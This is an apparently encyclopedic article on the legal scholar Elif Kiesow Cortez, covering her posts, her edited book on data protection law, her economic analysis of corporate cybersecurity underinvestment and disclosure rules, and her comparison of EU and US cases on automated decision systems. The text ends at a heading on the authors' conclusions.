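# Elif Kiesow Cortez: career and work on data protection, cybersecurity and AI regulation

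## Training, academic posts and editorial work

Elif Kiesow Cortez is a legal scholar who works on data protection, cybersecurity and AI regulation in the European Union and the United States. She trained in both law and economics, taught at The Hague University of Applied Sciences in the Netherlands, and has had a research affiliation with Stanford Law School since 2020. According to her biography in Kiesow Cortez (2021), *Data Protection Around the World*, which she edited while teaching in The Hague, her research aims to use economic analysis to solve "cooperation problems between public and private actors" in data protection and privacy.

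A cooperation problem arises when two sides would both do better by working together but each has a reason to hold back. For example, if a company quickly reports that someone has copied its customer records, a public authority can warn others and limit the damage, but the report may also provide the evidence for fining the company.

### Some basic concepts

Law and economics studies legal rules by looking at the incentives they create and the resulting costs and benefits. The University of Hamburg, where Kiesow Cortez did her doctoral research, introduces the subject to its law students by asking whether the present law deters fare dodgers and people who park illegally. Say a ticket costs €3 and the fine for travelling without one is €60. A passenger who cares only about money will buy the ticket if the chance of meeting an inspector is above 5%, since 5% of €60 is €3. Below that, dodging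 the fare is cheaper. The city can deter fare dodging by raising the fine or hiring more inspectors, but only hiring inspectors costs it much. A company deciding how far to comply with a data protection law faces a similar calculation, though its chance of getting caught and its potential loss are much harder to estimate.

*Privacy, Economics, and Regulation* traces the economics of privacy to around 1980, when some economists began to study the value of personal information and the effects of protecting it. One of them was Richard Posner, an American law professor. Kiesow Cortez cites his 1981 article "The Economics of Privacy" in the introduction to her book. Posner was sceptical of privacy laws, partly because they help people hide unflattering facts from employers and lenders.

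Posner's worry is a case of information asymmetry, where one side knows something important that the other cannot easily check. In his examples the individual holds the information, but in data security the company usually does. A customer who types a card number into an online shop cannot inspect the shop's servers, and so cannot easily reward shops with better security.

The agency problem arises when someone acting for others, such as a manager for shareholders, has different interests and better information than they do. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may put off spending on security, because the saving is immediate and the harm may come after the manager has left. Kiesow Cortez uses both ideas in her papers on why companies spend too little on protecting data.

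The central legal text is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and has applied it since May 2018, replacing a 1995 directive. Unlike a directive, which sets goals that each member country must meet through its own laws, a regulation binds people and companies directly. The GDPR still leaves some choices to national parliaments, such as the age at which a child can consent to an online service using their data.

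The regulation covers any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to use this information. People can demand a copy of what an organisation holds on them and, in some cases, demand that it delete the information. These duties also apply to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it or track their behaviour there.

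Public bodies called data protection authorities enforce the rules in each EU country. They handle complaints, investigate organisations and can fine them. The maximum fine for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million.

### Education and posts

The record of Kiesow Cortez's career consists mostly of short professional biographies, which people usually supply themselves. Two current ones are *Elif Kiesow Cortez*, from Stanford Law School, and *Elif Kiesow*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which certifies specialists in privacy and AI governance. They share whole sentences, so their agreement is weak confirmation of their contents. Both are good evidence of which posts she has held, but not of when she held them.

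Her first degrees were in law and in economics, according to her entry in Coursalytics, a commercial directory of executive courses. The entry doesn't give a university or year. Most of it matches the biography in her book almost word for word, so this detail probably came from her too.

She then did doctoral research at the University of Hamburg's Institute of Law and Economics, with funding from the DFG, Germany's main public research funder. The university describes itself as the first in Germany to offer full training in the economic analysis of law.

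During her doctorate she spent time at Harvard Business School and Berkeley's law school, where Stanford Law School says she was a visiting researcher. Stanford, the IAPP and the biography in the book all omit the title of her thesis, the year of her doctorate and the dates of the two visits.

Kiesow Cortez was then a John M. Olin Fellow in Law and Economics at Harvard Law School. The biographies do not give the years of this fellowship either, but she places it before her move to The Hague.

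She was a senior lecturer on the International and European Law programme at The Hague University of Applied Sciences, a Dutch institution that prepares students for particular professions. She taught and researched privacy and data protection rules, and coordinated two minors (packages of courses that students take alongside their main subject), one in legal technology and one in cybersecurity. She held the post by June 2020, when she signed the preface to her book. Her current Stanford and IAPP profiles don't mention the university, so the job has probably ended.

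In the same preface she thanks the cybersecurity centre at The Hague University of Applied Sciences for a research appointment but does not describe the work. The centre now has a research group on the legal aspects of cybersecurity, with projects on predictive technologies and the governance of large technology companies.

At Stanford, she is affiliated with the Transatlantic Technology Law Forum (TTLF), which the law schools of Stanford and the University of Vienna run together. Stanford Law School lists her as an affiliate since 2020, while the biography in her book, written that year, gives her title as "Fellow". The difference may just be a change of label. She does not appear in Stanford Law School's list of *Former Fellows*. Judging by that list, each fellow takes on a research project, usually comparing EU and American law on a question of technology or business, and many write it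 up as a working paper.

The papers appear in a series for sharing "work in progress", according to the University of Vienna's *TTLF Working Paper Series*, so they are not necessarily finished articles. Kiesow Cortez wrote No. 96 with Nestor Maslej, on court cases about automated decisions, and No. 107 with Jane Bambauer, Saikat Guha and Stephen Fleming, on policy and ethics for quantum technology. She wrote No. 125, *AI and Privacy Risks* (2024), alone, comparing the EU's AI law with a voluntary American framework. Her plan for an earlier project, *Towards AI Regulation*, also drew on both parts of her training, proposing to combine economic analysis with a comparison of legal cases.

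### Grants, advisory boards and certification

Her Stanford Law School profile credits her with research grants from the Dutch Research Council (NWO) and the US National Science Foundation for projects on technology governance. It does not name the projects, the sums or her partners, or show whether she led the research or joined a larger team. The profile also credits her with founding and leading an AI & LegalTech Lab.

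According to Stanford, Kiesow Cortez has been an advisory board member "for projects of" several institutions, which is a narrower claim than a seat on an institution's own board. The institutions include the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention, whose secretariat supports the international climate negotiations, and the European Research Council, which funds researchers in Europe on the basis of scientific merit. Neither Stanford nor the IAPP explains what she advised the UNFCCC about.

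Kiesow Cortez says that in 2018 she became an advisory member of the exam development board for the CIPP/E, the IAPP's certificate in European data protection law. The board helps decide what candidates have to know and which questions will test it. The GDPR began to apply that year, and many companies needed staff who understood it.

The only evidence for Kiesow Cortez's role on the European exam board comes from her biographies. IAPP's own page shows the CIPP/E certificate after her name, but its list of her contributions does not include that board. The list does include the Publications Advisory Board, for 2021–2022, and a later board for the association's AI governance exam. It may not go back as far as 2018.

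According to IAPP, she was also team lead for awareness and training in the Privacy Workforce Public Working Group, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Awareness and training covers teaching an organisation's own staff about privacy. The group was open to volunteers from companies, government and universities, who listed the tasks, knowledge and skills that privacy jobs require. Employers can use such a list to write job advertisements or identify what their staff still need to learn.

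Across these roles and her posts in The Hague, much of her work has been training the people who apply data protection law inside organisations. The book she edited is aimed at the same people.

### *Data Protection Around the World*

T.M.C. Asser Press in The Hague published the book in November 2020 with a 2021 copyright date, so citations differ on the year. It is volume 33 of the Information Technology and Law Series. Nine of its twelve chapters each cover one country: Belgium, Estonia, France, Greece and the Netherlands inside the EU, and Indonesia, Tanzania, Turkey and the United States outside it. Kiesow Cortez wrote the introduction and a closing chapter on future challenges. Together these fill fewer than twenty of the 279 pages, so the book is better evidence of which questions she thought worth asking than of how she would answer them.

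Her preface starts from the difficulty academics and practitioners have in working out which law applies when a possible data protection violation crosses a border. A Turkish hotel that advertises in German and takes bookings from guests in Germany, for instance, may have to satisfy both Turkish law and the GDPR. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, had called the GDPR the "gold standard" for protecting personal data. Other countries were meanwhile writing their own laws, and some interest groups objected that the European standard was too strict.

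In her introduction, Kiesow Cortez argues briefly that new technology and lives spent increasingly online produce more and more violations of privacy, which called for a new kind of law. She presents the GDPR as one example. Besides Posner, she cites the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who attacked the argument that people with nothing to hide lose nothing when others watch them. The preface adds that the GDPR also had an economic purpose, since its drafters tied it to the EU's plan for a single digital market, in which trustworthy rules would encourage online services to grow. The book is mainly a work of comparative law, and its framing otherwise includes little economics.

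Most of the country chapters follow the same order, and the editor seems to have given her contributors a common set of questions. The chapters describe the national law and its leading cases, compare it with the GDPR, identify the most pressing local issues and then consider what the GDPR will change. Kiesow Cortez prints an outline of Başak Erdoğan's chapter on Turkey that shows this method clearly. Erdoğan compares Turkish law with the GDPR on scope, terms, principles, exceptions, rights, duties and remedies. A separate part covers the Turkish data protection authority's activities and its nature as an institution. Because Turkey is outside the EU, the last part covers the GDPR's reach beyond EU borders and Turkey's efforts to bring its law into line with the GDPR.

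Els De Busser's chapter on Belgium addresses a different problem, since the GDPR applies there directly. It begins with the Belgian constitution and a 1992 data protection act, then turns to matters the GDPR left for Belgium to settle, including how the rules fit a federal state. The chapter uses two disputes as practical examples. In the first, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, had passed records to the US Treasury for its programme against terrorist financing. The second is the Belgian authority's case against Facebook over its tracking of people's browsing on other websites.

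The GDPR gives people a right to see the data that an organisation holds on them. In the Dutch chapter, Godelieve Alkemade and Joeri Toet discuss the use of this right to get documents from an opponent in a legal dispute. The rule was written to protect privacy, but it has also given litigants a cheap way to obtain documents.

Ireland is an obvious omission, because many large American technology companies have their European headquarters there, which makes the Irish data protection authority the lead regulator for much of what they do in the EU. Kiesow Cortez promises only a "snapshot" and concedes in the preface that national law was changing too fast for the book to capture fully. The chapters on Indonesia and Tanzania soon became outdated, as both countries passed general data protection laws in 2022.

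In the Estonian chapter, Kärt Salumaa-Lepik, Tanel Kerikmäe and Nele Nisu ask whether the GDPR's "enormous fines" will make organisations in Estonia take personal data more seriously. The question is still relevant because a company, like the fare dodger, can weigh the risk of a fine against the cost of complying.

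## Why companies underinvest in data protection and cybersecurity

In *Corporate Governance and Data Protection Risk in the US and the EU*, Kiesow Cortez (2021) used economic analysis to explain why companies that hold personal data are likely to spend too little on protecting it. The paper, No. 76 in the TTLF series, is largely a survey of academic research and professional reports. It belongs to her TTLF project *An Overview of the GDPR and the CCPA*, which compared the European law with the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in force since January 2020. She thought others had neglected the effect of laws that make companies report their data protection risks, and she wanted to study it.

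Kiesow Cortez attributes low spending to weak incentives and a mistaken view of the risk. She then considers what shareholders know about that risk and who has a reason to sue after a major breach.

### Losses that fall on others

A company that loses its customers' data pays for the investigation and repairs, and may lose some business. Its customers and their banks pay for much of the fraud that follows. Economists call these losses to others an externality, and a company that ignores them will spend less on protecting data than would be best for society.

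The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from her papers. Suppose a breach would cause €100 million of damage, and a €4 million security system would cut the chance of a breach from 10% to 4%. The system would prevent €6 million of damage on average, so it is worth its cost to society. But a company that would bear only €30 million of the damage would save just €1.8 million on average, so it does not invest. The system pays for itself only if the company would bear at least about €67 million of the damage.

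Companies choose how much security to buy, and each extra euro usually buys less protection than the last. *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025), a report by the French data protection authority CNIL, uses a model of this choice by the American researchers Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. CNIL's figures fit a version in which a company that spends z euros has a breach with probability 0.64 / (1 + z/100,000). A company that spends nothing has a 64% chance of a breach, and the first €100,000 halves it. If a breach costs the company L euros, its total expected cost is lowest at z = √(64,000 × L) − 100,000.

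For a company that would lose €400,000, that comes to €60,000. If the breach also costs other people €80,000, the best amount for society is about €75,000, so the company spends 20% too little. If others lose €800,000, the best amount is about €177,000 and the shortfall is 66%. CNIL concludes that actual underinvestment probably lies between 20% and 66%. But this range depends on the assumed curve and on a guess about how much others lose, and CNIL concedes that data on both spending and harm are very hard to get.

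CNIL enforces the GDPR in France, so it has an interest in showing that the law works. It cites surveys of French companies with at least ten employees. In 2015, 14.2% of them had updated their cybersecurity protocols in the previous year, and in 2019 the share was 18.3%. By 2022 it had fallen to 12.1%, lower than before the GDPR. Companies seem to have done extra work around the deadline and not kept it up.

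Many of the outsiders harmed by a breach are other companies. Malware can spread from one company's computers to another's, as WannaCry did across the world in 2017. A breach can also damage other companies' reputations. Customers tend to move to competitors after a large breach, but a small one can make them trust the whole industry less, including companies that were careful. CNIL compares the result to vaccination, where people can rely on everyone else's immunity without getting vaccinated themselves.

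### Misjudging the risk

In the illustration, the company bearing €70 million of the loss invests only because it knows how much the system lowers the chance of a breach. If it thought the reduction was 3 percentage points instead of 6, it would expect to gain €2.1 million and would not spend €4 million on the system. Kiesow Cortez treats such misperception as a separate problem.

She returned to it in *A Corporate Governance Approach to Cybersecurity Risk Disclosure* (2022), written with Martijn Dekker, who ran information security at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. They borrow an example from the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, in which someone secretly puts a rattlesnake in a neighbour's mailbox. If asked whether reaching in is risky, the neighbour would say no. A company with an undiscovered security flaw in its software is similarly unaware of its risk.

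Companies can also overestimate some risks. The article draws on a theory by Roger Kasperson and colleagues of how news coverage and public reactions amplify some risks. A board that has just read about ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, may overspend on that threat and neglect a less publicized one.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause does little about misperception. The company that expects a reduction of only 3 points would find the system worthwhile only if it had to bear €133 million, which is more than the entire loss. Better information would help, as would a rule requiring the system regardless of what the company believes. Article 32 of the GDPR takes the second approach by requiring organisations to keep security appropriate to the risk.

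### What shareholders cannot see

Shareholders want to know whether managers are making these calculations properly, but annual reports seldom show how many servers still need updates or which warnings managers have ignored. Companies may also be selective about what they volunteer. CNIL cites a 2018 study by Eli Amir and colleagues suggesting that a company with no duty to report does best by disclosing minor attacks and concealing serious ones.

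Kiesow Cortez infers from recent shareholder class actions that managers may know more than shareholders about data protection risks. In one case, investors sued the audience-measurement company Nielsen, alleging that it had misled them about how the GDPR would affect its business. But lawsuits are imperfect evidence of what managers knew, because shareholders often sue after a share price falls and their complaints contain only allegations.

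It can be hard for outsiders to learn the truth about a breach, as a case in the 2022 article's references shows. Investors sued the network equipment maker Ubiquiti in 2021, after a whistleblower accused it of covering up a "catastrophic" breach. US prosecutors later established that the whistleblower was an employee who had stolen the data himself and tried to extort money from the company, and he went to prison.

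### Lawsuits after a breach

When customers win compensation, part of the loss moves back to the company. In the illustration, a company that bears €30 million itself and expects to pay customers another €40 million will buy the system. If it expects only half the claims to succeed, it bears €50 million in total and gains €3 million from the system, which is too little to justify buying it. The incentive to invest therefore depends heavily on how easily customers can win compensation.

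In the United States, the main difficulty for breach victims who sue is proving harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people cannot claim damages in federal court only because they might suffer harm later, and many victims cannot show that anyone has misused their data. The CCPA partly addresses this problem for Californians. If poor security leads to the theft of certain kinds of data, each victim can claim an amount within a range set by the law, originally $100 to $750, without proving a financial loss. At the original minimum, claims from a million Californians would total $100 million.

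Such suits have become common. The IAPP's *US Data Privacy Litigation Article Series*, by Kibby and Bushey, cites a count of nearly 2,000 data privacy suits in federal courts in 2024. The count covers privacy disputes in general, so it overstates the pressure to prevent breaches.

In the EU, the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial loss and distress. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that fear of misuse after a breach can be enough to claim compensation, and that the organisation has to prove its security was adequate. A directive that has applied since June 2023 also requires EU countries to let approved consumer bodies sue on behalf of groups. Both changes came after the working paper. Individual awards are often small, though, and fines from data protection authorities remain the larger threat for most companies. Fines can make a company more careful, but they don't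 compensate the victims.

Shareholder suits do not compensate customers for their losses, because any settlement comes from the company or its insurer and goes to investors. These suits mostly punish misleading statements about security. Shareholders have had less success in holding directors responsible for the security itself. After hackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds in 2020, shareholders claimed that the directors had failed in their duty of oversight, but a Delaware court dismissed the claim. According to the American law firm Proskauer (2022), the court observed that no Delaware case had imposed such liability "based solely on failure to monitor business risk". The court left open whether a future case could.

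By that reasoning, a director who neglects security takes less legal risk than one who misdescribes it. The court also noted that the shareholders had cited no change in the law that required SolarWinds to oversee cybersecurity differently. Newer rules may give later plaintiffs a better argument.

### Security chiefs and their managers

In the 2022 article, Kiesow Cortez and Dekker argue that cybersecurity worsens agency problems between a company's managers and shareholders. They attribute this to high uncertainty, technical complexity and incentives that may conflict.

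Shareholders cannot easily judge a manager's security spending by its results, since a year without a breach can mean either good protection or good luck. A security chief explains technical weaknesses to executives, who summarise them for the board, which then tells shareholders what it thinks they need to know. Each has some reason to soften the message, and few listeners can check it. *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study of when boards' oversight of cybersecurity is substantive and when it is merely symbolic, quotes a view that most boards are "simply completely incapable of overseeing cyber risk".

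Competition may also matter. Kiesow Cortez and Dekker cite research by Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues, who found that companies with less competition were more likely to suffer an attack. They suggest that such companies may invest less because they do not expect to lose customers. That is plausible, but dominant companies may also be more attractive targets.

The authors interviewed heads of security at leading financial companies in the Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg). The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the researcher prepares topics but can follow up on unexpected answers. The region's financial sector was already moving its services online quickly when staff began working from home during the pandemic in 2020, which exposed companies to more attacks.

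The authors write that managers appear to be paying more attention to cybersecurity, and they discuss possible causes. They document pressures including shareholder suits, new reporting duties, large fines, and investors' interest in privacy as part of a company's social responsibility. One of their examples is Amazon, which lost $130 billion in market value in July 2021 after news of an $886 million data protection fine. Amazon had also just published disappointing results, so the fine may explain little of the fall.

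The authors predict that attention will grow unevenly and meet obstacles, because security chiefs will still have to explain uncertain, technical risks to people with other priorities.

The interviews are good evidence of how security chiefs in large financial companies saw their problems during the pandemic, but they cannot show how much those companies underinvested or whether closer attention from management led to fewer breaches. Security chiefs also have a professional interest in larger budgets. Dekker did the same job as the people in the study, which probably helped him ask good questions but also made him more likely to share their assumptions. Banks face closer supervision than most companies and lose money directly when thieves get into their systems, so underinvestment may well be worse elsewhere.

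### What companies must disclose

If shareholders and customers lack information, an obvious remedy is to make companies provide it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011 and 2018 and adopted binding rules in July 2023. The EU spreads these duties over several laws, mainly the GDPR, the NIS2 Directive on organisations in important sectors such as energy and health, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for finance. DORA was still a proposal when Kiesow Cortez and Dekker discussed it, and has applied since January 2025.

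| Rule | Who receives the information | What and when |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, Form 8-K | Investors and the public | Material incidents, within four business days of the company deciding that they are material |
| SEC, annual report | Investors and the public | How the company manages cybersecurity risk, and what the board and management do |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Data protection authority | Breaches of personal data, within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
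| GDPR, Article 34 | The people affected | Breaches that pose a high risk to them, without undue delay |
| NIS2 | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Significant incidents, with a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 |
| DORA | Financial supervisor | Major IT incidents, usually within 24 hours |

An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four-day period can start long after the attack. The US Justice Department can also authorise a delay for reasons of national security or public safety. AT&T learned in April 2024 that someone claimed to have copied its customers' call records. It told investors in July, after the department authorised two delays.

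The American rules are mainly for investors, while most European reports go to authorities and stay confidential. But companies listed in the EU must publish information likely to move their share price, which can include a serious breach. The NIS2 directive targets managers more directly. They must approve and oversee security measures and can be held liable if they fail to.

### Does disclosure improve security?

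Opponents of the SEC's rules predicted that companies would either publish empty phrases or help attackers. Kiesow Cortez and Dekker acknowledge the second danger, citing a 2013 article by Matthew Ferraro on the risk that criminals will use disclosed weaknesses to plan attacks. They also doubt how well companies process and communicate technical information, which suggests that a duty to disclose will not be enough by itself.

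Later research supports that doubt. In *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026) studied the first annual statements that 3,440 American companies made under the new rules, judging their quality by length, repetition and specificity. Quality varied a good deal, partly with a company's size, its auditor and what similar companies wrote, but not with whether the company had suffered an earlier incident. Investors and analysts hardly reacted to the statements.

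Investors may have reacted weakly because they found the statements uninformative, or because they had already learned what mattered from reports of particular incidents. Haapamäki and Sihvonen add that companies can have good reason to be vague, because details of their defences would help attackers. But outsiders then cannot tell whether a company is protecting good defences or has none. Industry experts told the researchers that the rule's main benefit was making companies document their procedures internally. If so, the rule might improve security even if it has little effect on investors, but the study did not measure security.

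Reports of actual incidents have often been thin too. BreachRx, which sells software for handling incidents, reviewed 71 reports from 47 companies and found that 52% contained only vague standard wording, according to Axios' *SEC disclosure rules baffle companies, one year later* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) likewise found few reports and little detail. In *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), however, lawyers at the firm Greenberg Traurig observed that recent reports gave more detail about the systems and data involved, especially when the incident was material.

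Many companies report cybersecurity incidents outside the section of SEC Form 8-K meant for material ones. The dataset in *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) contains 309 filings about cybersecurity incidents, from before and after the rule that created the section, and only 48 use it. Since the rule took effect, companies have reported about two thirds of incidents elsewhere, mostly under a general heading for other events. This is not necessarily evasion, because the SEC said in May 2024 that companies should keep the new section for material incidents.

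*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) reviews past studies and reports that companies wrote more about cybersecurity after earlier SEC guidance asked them to, but researchers still disagree about whether they wrote anything more useful. In *Privacy policies and consumer data extraction*, Ramadorai, Uettwiller and Walther (2025) examined more than 5,000 American companies and found that privacy policies differed significantly within the same industry, which shows that legal documents do not have to be uniform. Specific details in a privacy policy help an attacker less than those in a cybersecurity disclosure, because the policy mostly describes how a company uses data.

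The best evidence that disclosure reduces harm comes from laws that require a company to tell people when it has lost their data. CNIL cites two studies of these laws, one of which found 6.1% less identity theft and the other 2.5% less. A notice lets people block a card or watch their accounts, and the prospect of sending one gives the company a reason to avoid breaches. CNIL uses these percentages to estimate that the GDPR's duty to notify people has prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion of losses in the EU. But the studies used American data, and CNIL had to make assumptions about how long victims continue to shop less online.

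Breach notices also work less well when customers have no good alternative. Someone who leaves a large social network after a breach loses contact with everyone still on it, so most people stay, and the company risks less by notifying them. CNIL therefore argues that the law needs to set security standards as well as require notices.

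## From data protection to AI regulation

Data protection law applied to automated decisions long before the EU had a law on AI, because most such decisions use personal data. The GDPR, for example, limits important decisions that software makes alone, such as refusing someone a loan. For the TTLF project *Towards AI Regulation: EU vs. US*, Kiesow Cortez proposed to study how American and European courts had handled such software and to compare their reasoning with the EU's draft AI law. She hoped to make the law more predictable for people who build and use AI.

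The first results appeared on 30 December 2022 in a long working paper, *Adjudication of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making Cases* (Kiesow Cortez and Maslej, 2022). Nestor Maslej managed the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on AI from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). A shorter version, published in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* in 2023, contains hardly any of the economic analysis set out in the project plan.

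Kiesow Cortez also worked on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2023* (2023), for which she helped search American court records from 2000 to 2022 for terms such as "machine learning". The search found 110 cases in 2022, 6.5 times as many as in 2016. Some only mentioned AI in passing, so the count is better evidence of growing talk of AI in court than of growing conflict over it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page identifies a database of judicial decisions as a further aim. It also lists the AI & LegalTech Lab, which she founded, as part of The Hague University of Applied Sciences and describes her as still leading it. Stanford Law School describes her leadership in the past tense, and neither source gives dates.

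### Choosing the cases

When Kiesow Cortez and Maslej wrote, the EU AI Act was still a draft, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. It set stricter duties for riskier uses, and they explain its four risk levels with examples. The draft banned a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those for recruiting staff or judging creditworthiness, needed an assessment before sale and risk management afterwards. Chatbot operators only had to tell people they were talking to a machine, and spam filters carried no duties.

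The working paper covers seven American cases and, by its own count, six European ones. The journal article keeps the European decisions but groups them into three case studies, and cuts the American cases to three. One of the four American cases it drops was about whether an AI system can be the inventor on a patent, which has little to do with automated decisions about people.

All the cases date from 2017 to 2022. The authors say they chose cases that would probably count as high-risk under the draft, though in their conclusion they claim this only for some. The last column of the table shows how the same use would probably be treated in the EU under the Act as adopted in 2024.

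| Case | What the software did | Decision | Likely status under the adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits cases | Flagged possible fraud | Court stopped one system (2020); €2.75 million fine over another (2021) | High-risk, if the system counts as AI |
| Budapest Bank, Hungary | Detected emotions in customer calls | €634,000 fine (2022) | High-risk if it analyses voices |
| Clearview AI; France, Italy and Greece | Matched faces against scraped photos | Three fines of €20 million (2022) | Banned |
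| *Flores v. Stanford*, New York | Predicted reoffending | Plaintiffs' expert could examine it (2021) | High-risk |
| *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, California | Recommended online groups | Claims dismissed (2017) | Not high-risk |
| *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises*, Michigan | Flagged unemployment fraud | Plaintiffs could sue (2020) | Probably not AI |

Most of the European decisions come from data protection authorities that had investigated an organisation and found that it broke the law. The American rulings come from trial courts and deal with who may sue, who may see the evidence and whether a website is immune. None decides whether the software treated anyone lawfully. The authors concede that the cases do not allow direct comparison across the Atlantic, and this difference is a large part of the reason. Six hand-picked case studies also can't show how often courts side with the people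 affected.

### The Dutch benefits cases

SyRI, short for "system risk indication" in Dutch, let the authorities combine records such as those on tax, housing, debts and benefits. The software compared these records with a risk model and flagged people an agency might want to investigate for fraud. The government did not tell these people they had been flagged. It also kept the model secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt.

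Civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal.

Kiesow Cortez and Maslej describe the case as centring on algorithmic bias, but the court ruled against the law because it was too opaque and its safeguards were too weak to justify such an intrusion. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. The judges also warned that SyRI might discriminate against poorer people and migrants, since the authorities had used it in so-called problem neighbourhoods. They could not establish whether it had, because the government had not shown them how the model worked.

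The court found SyRI unlawful on privacy and transparency grounds. Bias was one of the dangers that nobody could rule out because the system was secret. A government designing a replacement would therefore have to do more than remove bias, since under the court's reasoning even an unbiased model needs rules that outsiders can check.

The evidence of discrimination is much stronger in the other Dutch case. The tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit and each month sent the 100 riskiest to staff for review. From March 2016 to October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In November 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this, for storing data on people's second nationality, and for using nationality in searches for organised fraud.

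The article links the government's resignation in January 2021 to the discovery of bias in this algorithm, but the scandal was wider. Officials had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and strict rules made families repay a whole year's benefit over small errors. A parliamentary report on these injustices led to the resignation. Better software would have spared some parents an investigation, but it would not have changed the repayment rules.

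### Emotion analysis at Budapest Bank

Budapest Bank recorded its customer service calls, and each night software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. The bank stored the results with the recordings for 45 days. Staff used a list of customers who seemed angry or dissatisfied to decide whom to call back.

Companies may record calls in the EU if they follow the GDPR's rules. The Hungarian data protection authority objected to the emotion analysis because the bank had not told customers about it and gave them no practical way to object. The bank's impact assessment, a document examining the risks of its plans to people's rights, acknowledged that the analysis posed a high risk. But the authority found that the assessment barely dealt with emotions and contained no effective safeguards, and that the bank had known about these shortcomings.

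Since February 2025, the adopted AI Act has banned software that infers emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not protect bank customers. According to the Commission's guidelines, a call centre may track its customers' emotions but not its employees'. Emotion recognition is a high-risk use when applied to customers, and the company has to tell them about it.

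The Act's emotion rules also cover only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as the sound of a voice or the look of a face. A program that searches a transcript for angry words falls outside them. Members of the European Parliament had proposed widening the definition to cover thoughts and states of mind, but the final version is still limited to biometric data. A bank could therefore avoid these rules by analysing only the words, although the GDPR would still apply.

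### Michigan's fraud detection system

MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment agency's system, was far simpler than most of what people now call AI. It followed logic trees, or chains of if-then rules. When an employer's wage records did not match a worker's benefit claim, MiDAS sent the worker a questionnaire. If no answer came in time, it classified the worker as having knowingly hidden something. It then issued notices ending any current benefits and, if the worker did not appeal within 30 days, a demand for repayment with interest and a penalty.

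Many people missed the deadline because they never saw the notices. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, so someone accused over $2,000 might owe $10,000 before interest. A state review later found that 93% of about 22,000 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong.

In *Cahoo*, five claimants sued two companies that had helped build the system, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing, among other things, that agency staff had taken part in the decisions and that nobody could trace the harm to the contractors. In December 2020 the judge let the claim continue.

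The judge ruled only that the claimants had standing, which in an American federal court requires a real injury, a link between the injury and the defendant, and a remedy that the court could provide. To win, the claimants would still have had to prove that the companies violated their right to a fair procedure. Kiesow Cortez and Maslej therefore overstate the ruling in one passage, where they write that it made the contractors legally liable and present it as a warning to other developers. Elsewhere in the article they write more cautiously that contractors could become liable, which the ruling does support.

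Even a chance of liability gives contractors a reason to test for false accusations, much as compensation claims encourage spending on data security.

Claimants eventually got money from the state. In *Bauserman*, a separate case about the same system, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could seek damages for violations of the state constitution. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

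### Faces, trade secrets and recommendations

Clearview AI, an American company, collected more than 20 billion images of faces from public websites and sold police forces a tool for searching them. The French data protection authority reasoned that people who post a photo publicly do not expect a company to turn it into a biometric profile. Authorities in France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, but collecting the money from an American company has proved difficult. The Dutch authority added a €30.5 million fine in 2024. In Britain, a tribunal cancelled a £7.5 million fine in 2023 because it thought the regulator lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025.

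*Flores v. Stanford* concerned COMPAS, a program that New York's parole board used to estimate the risk of reoffending. People serving life sentences for crimes they committed as minors argued that COMPAS counted their youth against them. The developer, Northpointe, did not want their expert to see how the program weighted age, because she was a prominent critic of the company. The court allowed her to examine the material under a confidentiality order. Judges can protect a trade secret and still let the other side examine it, but this helps less if even the developers do not understand how their model reaches its results.

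In *Dyroff*, a mother sued a social network after her son died from drugs he bought from a dealer he met there. The site's algorithms had recommended drug-related groups to him. The court held that the site had no duty to warn him and that its recommendations were covered by a federal law that protects websites from liability for their users' content. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2019. In 2024, another appeals court read the law more narrowly and let a mother sue TikTok over a dangerous challenge its algorithm had recommended to her daughter.

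The AI Index also profiled *Flores* (2021) and *Dyroff* (2017). Both decisions came from trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other judges, but Stanford HAI attributed them to federal appeals courts.

### The authors' conclusions

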